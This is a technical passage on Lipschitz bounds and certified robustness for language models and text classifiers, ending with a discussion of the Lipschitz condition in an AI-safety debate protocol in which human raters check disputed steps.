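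Another difficulty is that the input norm measures only the largest change in any token, so replacing one token counts as much as replacing all of them. If all token vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, every prompt is within 1.4 of every other prompt of the same length. A certificate that covered one arbitrary replacement would then cover every prompt of that length, so the model would have to predict the same next token for all of them. Euclidean distance over the whole prompt avoids this, since replacing 100 tokens gives ten times the distance of replacing one.

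### From the next token to a whole answer

A language model writes by choosing a token, appending it to the prompt and running again. Suppose it always picks the token with the highest score, and two prompts differ by a small distance r. If the first token's margin is large enough, both runs pick the same token. Appending that token to both prompts leaves the distance at r, so the same argument applies to the next step. The whole answer is therefore certain to stay the same if every margin is large enough, and the smallest margin determines its certified radius. For the model with bound 10, a smallest margin of 5 gives a radius of 5/3,160, or about 0.0016, which is roughly 1/900 of the distance to a different token.

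A single near-tie between tokens can break this guarantee. If "Yes" and "No" have scores of 5.001 and 5.000, a tiny change can reverse their order. The inputs to the next step then differ by a whole token, and the text that follows supports a different answer in each run. The map from prompt to answer has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz bound even if the network has one.

Most systems also sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. If no score moves by more than 0.02, two runs can share random numbers in a way that makes them pick different tokens at most 1% of the time. Over 500 tokens, however, the chance that the two answers are identical could be as low as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. With a bound of 10, even this guarantee would require prompts less than 0.00001 apart.

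Stability and acceptability are different properties. If someone adds "not" to the question "Which of these mushrooms are poisonous?", an unchanged answer can become dangerous. An answer can also remain correct when every word of it changes.

### Must a useful model be sensitive?

The mushroom example suggests that a model that understands language must sometimes react strongly to a single word, and even a small Lipschitz bound can allow this. Suppose that "not" should reverse a preference of 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no". Each of the two scores has to move by about 2.2, which is an RMS change of only 0.014 over a vocabulary of 50,000. Across a distance of 1.4, a bound of 0.01 would allow this change, so a bound of 10 does not by itself prevent a model from understanding negation. Guaranteeing that no single replacement could overturn such a preference would require a bound below 0.005.

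A stronger version of the objection applies to long texts. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies functions that turn a string of n bits into a single output. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. It is 1 for the function that returns the first bit and grows as √n for a majority vote. It is n for parity (whether the number of ones is even), because flipping any bit changes the answer. A chain of negations works like parity, since each additional "not" reverses the answer.

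Earlier researchers proved that in a transformer without layer norm, reversing one of n bits changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks as 1/n. Attention causes this. If queries and keys have RMS norms of at most 1 and the model divides their dot products by their dimension d, all attention scores lie between −1 and 1. One token among 1,000 can then receive at most e/(e + 999/e), or 0.7%, of the attention in any head, so a single "not" in a long document would have very little effect on the output.

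Slightly larger norms remove much of this restriction. Giving half of the attention to one of 1,000 tokens requires a score gap of ln 999, or about 6.9, which is possible if queries and keys have norms of about 1.9. The required gap grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Hahn and Rofin point out that transformers easily learn to return the first bit, so the 1/n result underestimates what real models can do.

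Parity remains hard for a different reason. Hahn and Rofin proved that, apart from a term that vanishes for long inputs,

C · (average of B²) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n ln n).

Here C grows with the weight norms, and B measures how much the network's layer norms magnify differences. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly as √n, so the weights or the magnification must grow with the length of the input. In a model with fixed norm limits and no layer norm, neither can grow. Hahn and Rofin also proved that if a transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights typically ruins the answer on long enough inputs. In networks they trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, this sensitivity to weight changes rose steadily with length for parity and stayed orders of magnitude lower for the first bit, majority and the average.

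Intermediate steps largely remove the problem. If the model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, networks trained this way remained insensitive to weight changes at lengths of around 300. The whole output is still highly sensitive, because flipping the first bit flips every later result. A model can therefore be useful with a modest bound on each step, but that bound guarantees little about the whole answer.

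These theorems apply only to very long inputs and to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models attend only to earlier tokens. Hahn and Rofin also stress that low sensitivity does not always help on real data.

### Better distances and continuous inputs

One can answer the sensitivity objection by choosing a distance that fits the task. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) proposes the Levenshtein distance for text, which is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It suits typing errors but does not measure meaning. "The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved" differ by one character, yet a good classifier should treat them differently. A distance that puts synonyms close together and opposites far apart would be better, but someone would have to define it first.

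A bound can also be local, covering only texts close to a given one. Because text is discrete, one could test all of these nearby texts, but a 1,000-token prompt has about 50 million variants that differ in a single token, and the number rises steeply with each further edit.

Bounds are easier to apply to inputs that vary continuously, such as the pixels of the images that some models also read. Inside a network, an error in one layer's activations acts as a small input change for the remaining layers, so their bound limits its effect. For example, rounding token vectors to BF16 changes each entry by at most 1/256 of its size. In the model with bound 10, a margin of about 12.4 guarantees that this rounding leaves the next token unchanged. An 8-bit format with four significant binary digits can change each entry by up to 1/16 of its size, which raises the required margin to about 200. Rounding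 in later layers would need its own terms.

A network's output also varies continuously with its weights. Rounding a 1,024 × 1,024 orthogonal matrix to BF16 changes it by at most 0.125 in spectral norm, which is roughly 40 times the typical change of about 0.003 if the rounding errors behave like random noise. Other orthogonal layers do not enlarge the resulting error in the output, provided the activations between them have slope at most 1.

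### Certificates for text classifiers

Researchers have proved robustness for text, mostly for classifiers that give each text a single label. One method, interval bound propagation, handles word substitutions. For each word, it finds a range for every entry of the word's vector, wide enough to include all permitted synonyms, then calculates the range of each later value in the network. If a and b lie between 0 and 1, for instance, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. No permitted substitution can make the prediction wrong if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final range. If any word could replace any other at every position, the ranges would include every sentence of that length, so the method needs short lists of synonyms. It also cannot handle insertions or deletions, which change the length of the input.

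*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents a classifier that is 1-Lipschitz in edit distance. The classifier represents each character by 150 numbers, applies one convolution with 100 outputs and a ReLU, sums the results over all positions, and computes the class scores. The convolution has 75,000 or 150,000 weights, depending on the data set, so the model is about a thousand times smaller than the 145-million-parameter transformers.

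Layers inside the network work with sequences of vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare these sequences with an extension of edit distance. It aligns two sequences, and inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's length to the total, while replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. A kernel that spans q characters has q weight matrices, and each character passes through all of them in turn, so the convolution's Lipschitz bound is the sum of their norms. Dividing each layer by its bound makes the classifier 1-Lipschitz. The certified number of edits is then the margin rounded down to a whole number, so a margin of 2.5 certifies two edits.

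For each data set, the table shows percentages for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The exact robust accuracy comes from testing every neighbor.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
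| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News (articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

The certificates are close to the exact values on Fake-News, where the test used only 50 articles, and much too conservative elsewhere. But computing an AG-News certificate took about 0.01 seconds, while testing every neighbor took 29 seconds.

On SST-2, a classifier that always gives the more common answer would be right 55.7% of the time. No edit could change its prediction, so its certified accuracy would also be 55.7%, about three times the 18.7% in the table. The constraint also reduced clean accuracy. In a separate SST-2 test, ordinary training produced a model with a bound of about 450, 86.1% clean accuracy and zero certified accuracy. The 1-Lipschitz version had 65.6% clean accuracy and 10.7% certified accuracy.

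Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why this method does not yet extend to transformers. A tokenizer groups characters before the network receives them, so one typing error can change several tokens, and no one has a Lipschitz bound for that step. Transformers that read single characters avoid the tokenizer but tend to perform poorly, and ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound either.

Randomized smoothing avoids these obstacles because it works with any classifier. For text, the program hides or deletes random words before the vote instead of adding noise to pixels. Suppose it keeps 10 words out of 50 at random. If someone changes two words, the chance that at least one of them is among those kept is

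1 − (40 · 39)/(50 · 49) ≈ 0.36.

In all other cases, the classifier receives the same words as before, so no class's share of the vote can change by more than 36 percentage points. With two classes, a class with 90% of the vote therefore keeps its majority after any change to two words, but may lose it after a change to three. The classifier has to reach that 90% while seeing only a fifth of the text.

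*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to large language models used as classifiers. It fills the hidden positions with synonyms of the original words and discards versions whose meaning differs from that of the main group. This preserves more of the sentence but weakens the guarantee. The calculation above requires that a hidden word have no effect on the vote, but its synonyms reveal its meaning. For a one-word review with that word hidden, the formula allows no change in the vote when "good" is replaced by "bad", although their synonyms would produce opposite results. The certificate also applies to text that a language model has already shortened, so an edit to the original could change which words remain.

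Deleting words instead of masking them also covers insertions, because two texts that differ by a few edits can become identical once the affected words are gone. If the program deletes each token with probability 0.9, replacing one token changes a class's share of the vote by at most 0.1, and replacing four changes it by at most 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raised the deletion rate for longer texts, which can lose more words and still be recognizable. This increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has ten million neighbors at one replacement, and about five replacements are enough to reach 10³⁰.

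As with images, the guarantee holds only with high probability and requires running the model many times. Voting also makes little sense for long free-form answers, because they are rarely identical. But smoothing can bound the average of any score between 0 and 1, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this for text safety as well as classification. If the score comes from a system that detects harmful text, the certificate applies directly to whether the output is acceptable, but it is only as reliable as that system.

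### The Lipschitz condition in debate

Newhouse and colleagues also mention AI safety protocols as a possible use of input–output bounds, citing *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The Lipschitz condition in that paper, however, applies to something other than a network's inputs and outputs.

In a debate, two AI systems argue over whether a long piece of reasoning is correct, so that people need to check only a small part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review has many steps, and some require human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. System A carries out the review and states, for each judgment, the probability that a person would say yes. System B can stop the review at any step it disputes. Human raters then judge that step alone,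 and A wins if their answers roughly match its stated probability.

Small errors can accumulate in such a process. If every stated probability is slightly wrong, the final verdict may change even though no single step looks suspicious. The Lipschitz condition limits how much the verdict can change. A plan is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of human answers by at most ε changes the probability of its final verdict by at most Kε. A plan that picks one of 100 questions at random and adopts the answer has K = 1. A plan that concludes "yes" only if all 100 answers are yes is far more sensitive, because lowering the probability of each yes from 1 to 0.99 lowers the probability of a final "yes" from 1 to 0.37.

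The required number of human judgments grows as K² but does not depend on the number of steps T. Debate therefore saves effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. The published protocol is also far from practical, because its constants imply about 20 million judgments of the disputed step for K = 1. Those constants serve to make the proof work, and a careful design might need far fewer judgments.

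This K measures how much a plan's verdict depends on human judgments, whereas a network's Lipschitz bound measures how much its scores depend on its input vectors. A network could follow either the fragile plan or the robust one, whether it has a small Lipschitz bound or none, so norm constraints on the debating systems' weights do not establish the condition that the theorem needs.

The two might be connected if a network replaced the human raters. Suppose the network's answers and the raters' answers both have Lipschitz bound L in some distance between questions. If they agree to within ε on one question, they agree to within ε + 2Lr on any question at distance r from it. But this again requires a suitable distance for text. The condition also depends on the largest error over all questions, so it guarantees nothing if the network is completely wrong about even one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues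 leave open whether debate can tolerate wrong judgments on a limited set of questions. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 follow-up, replaces the two competing systems with one, but its protocols still verify computations that consult an outside source of judgments.
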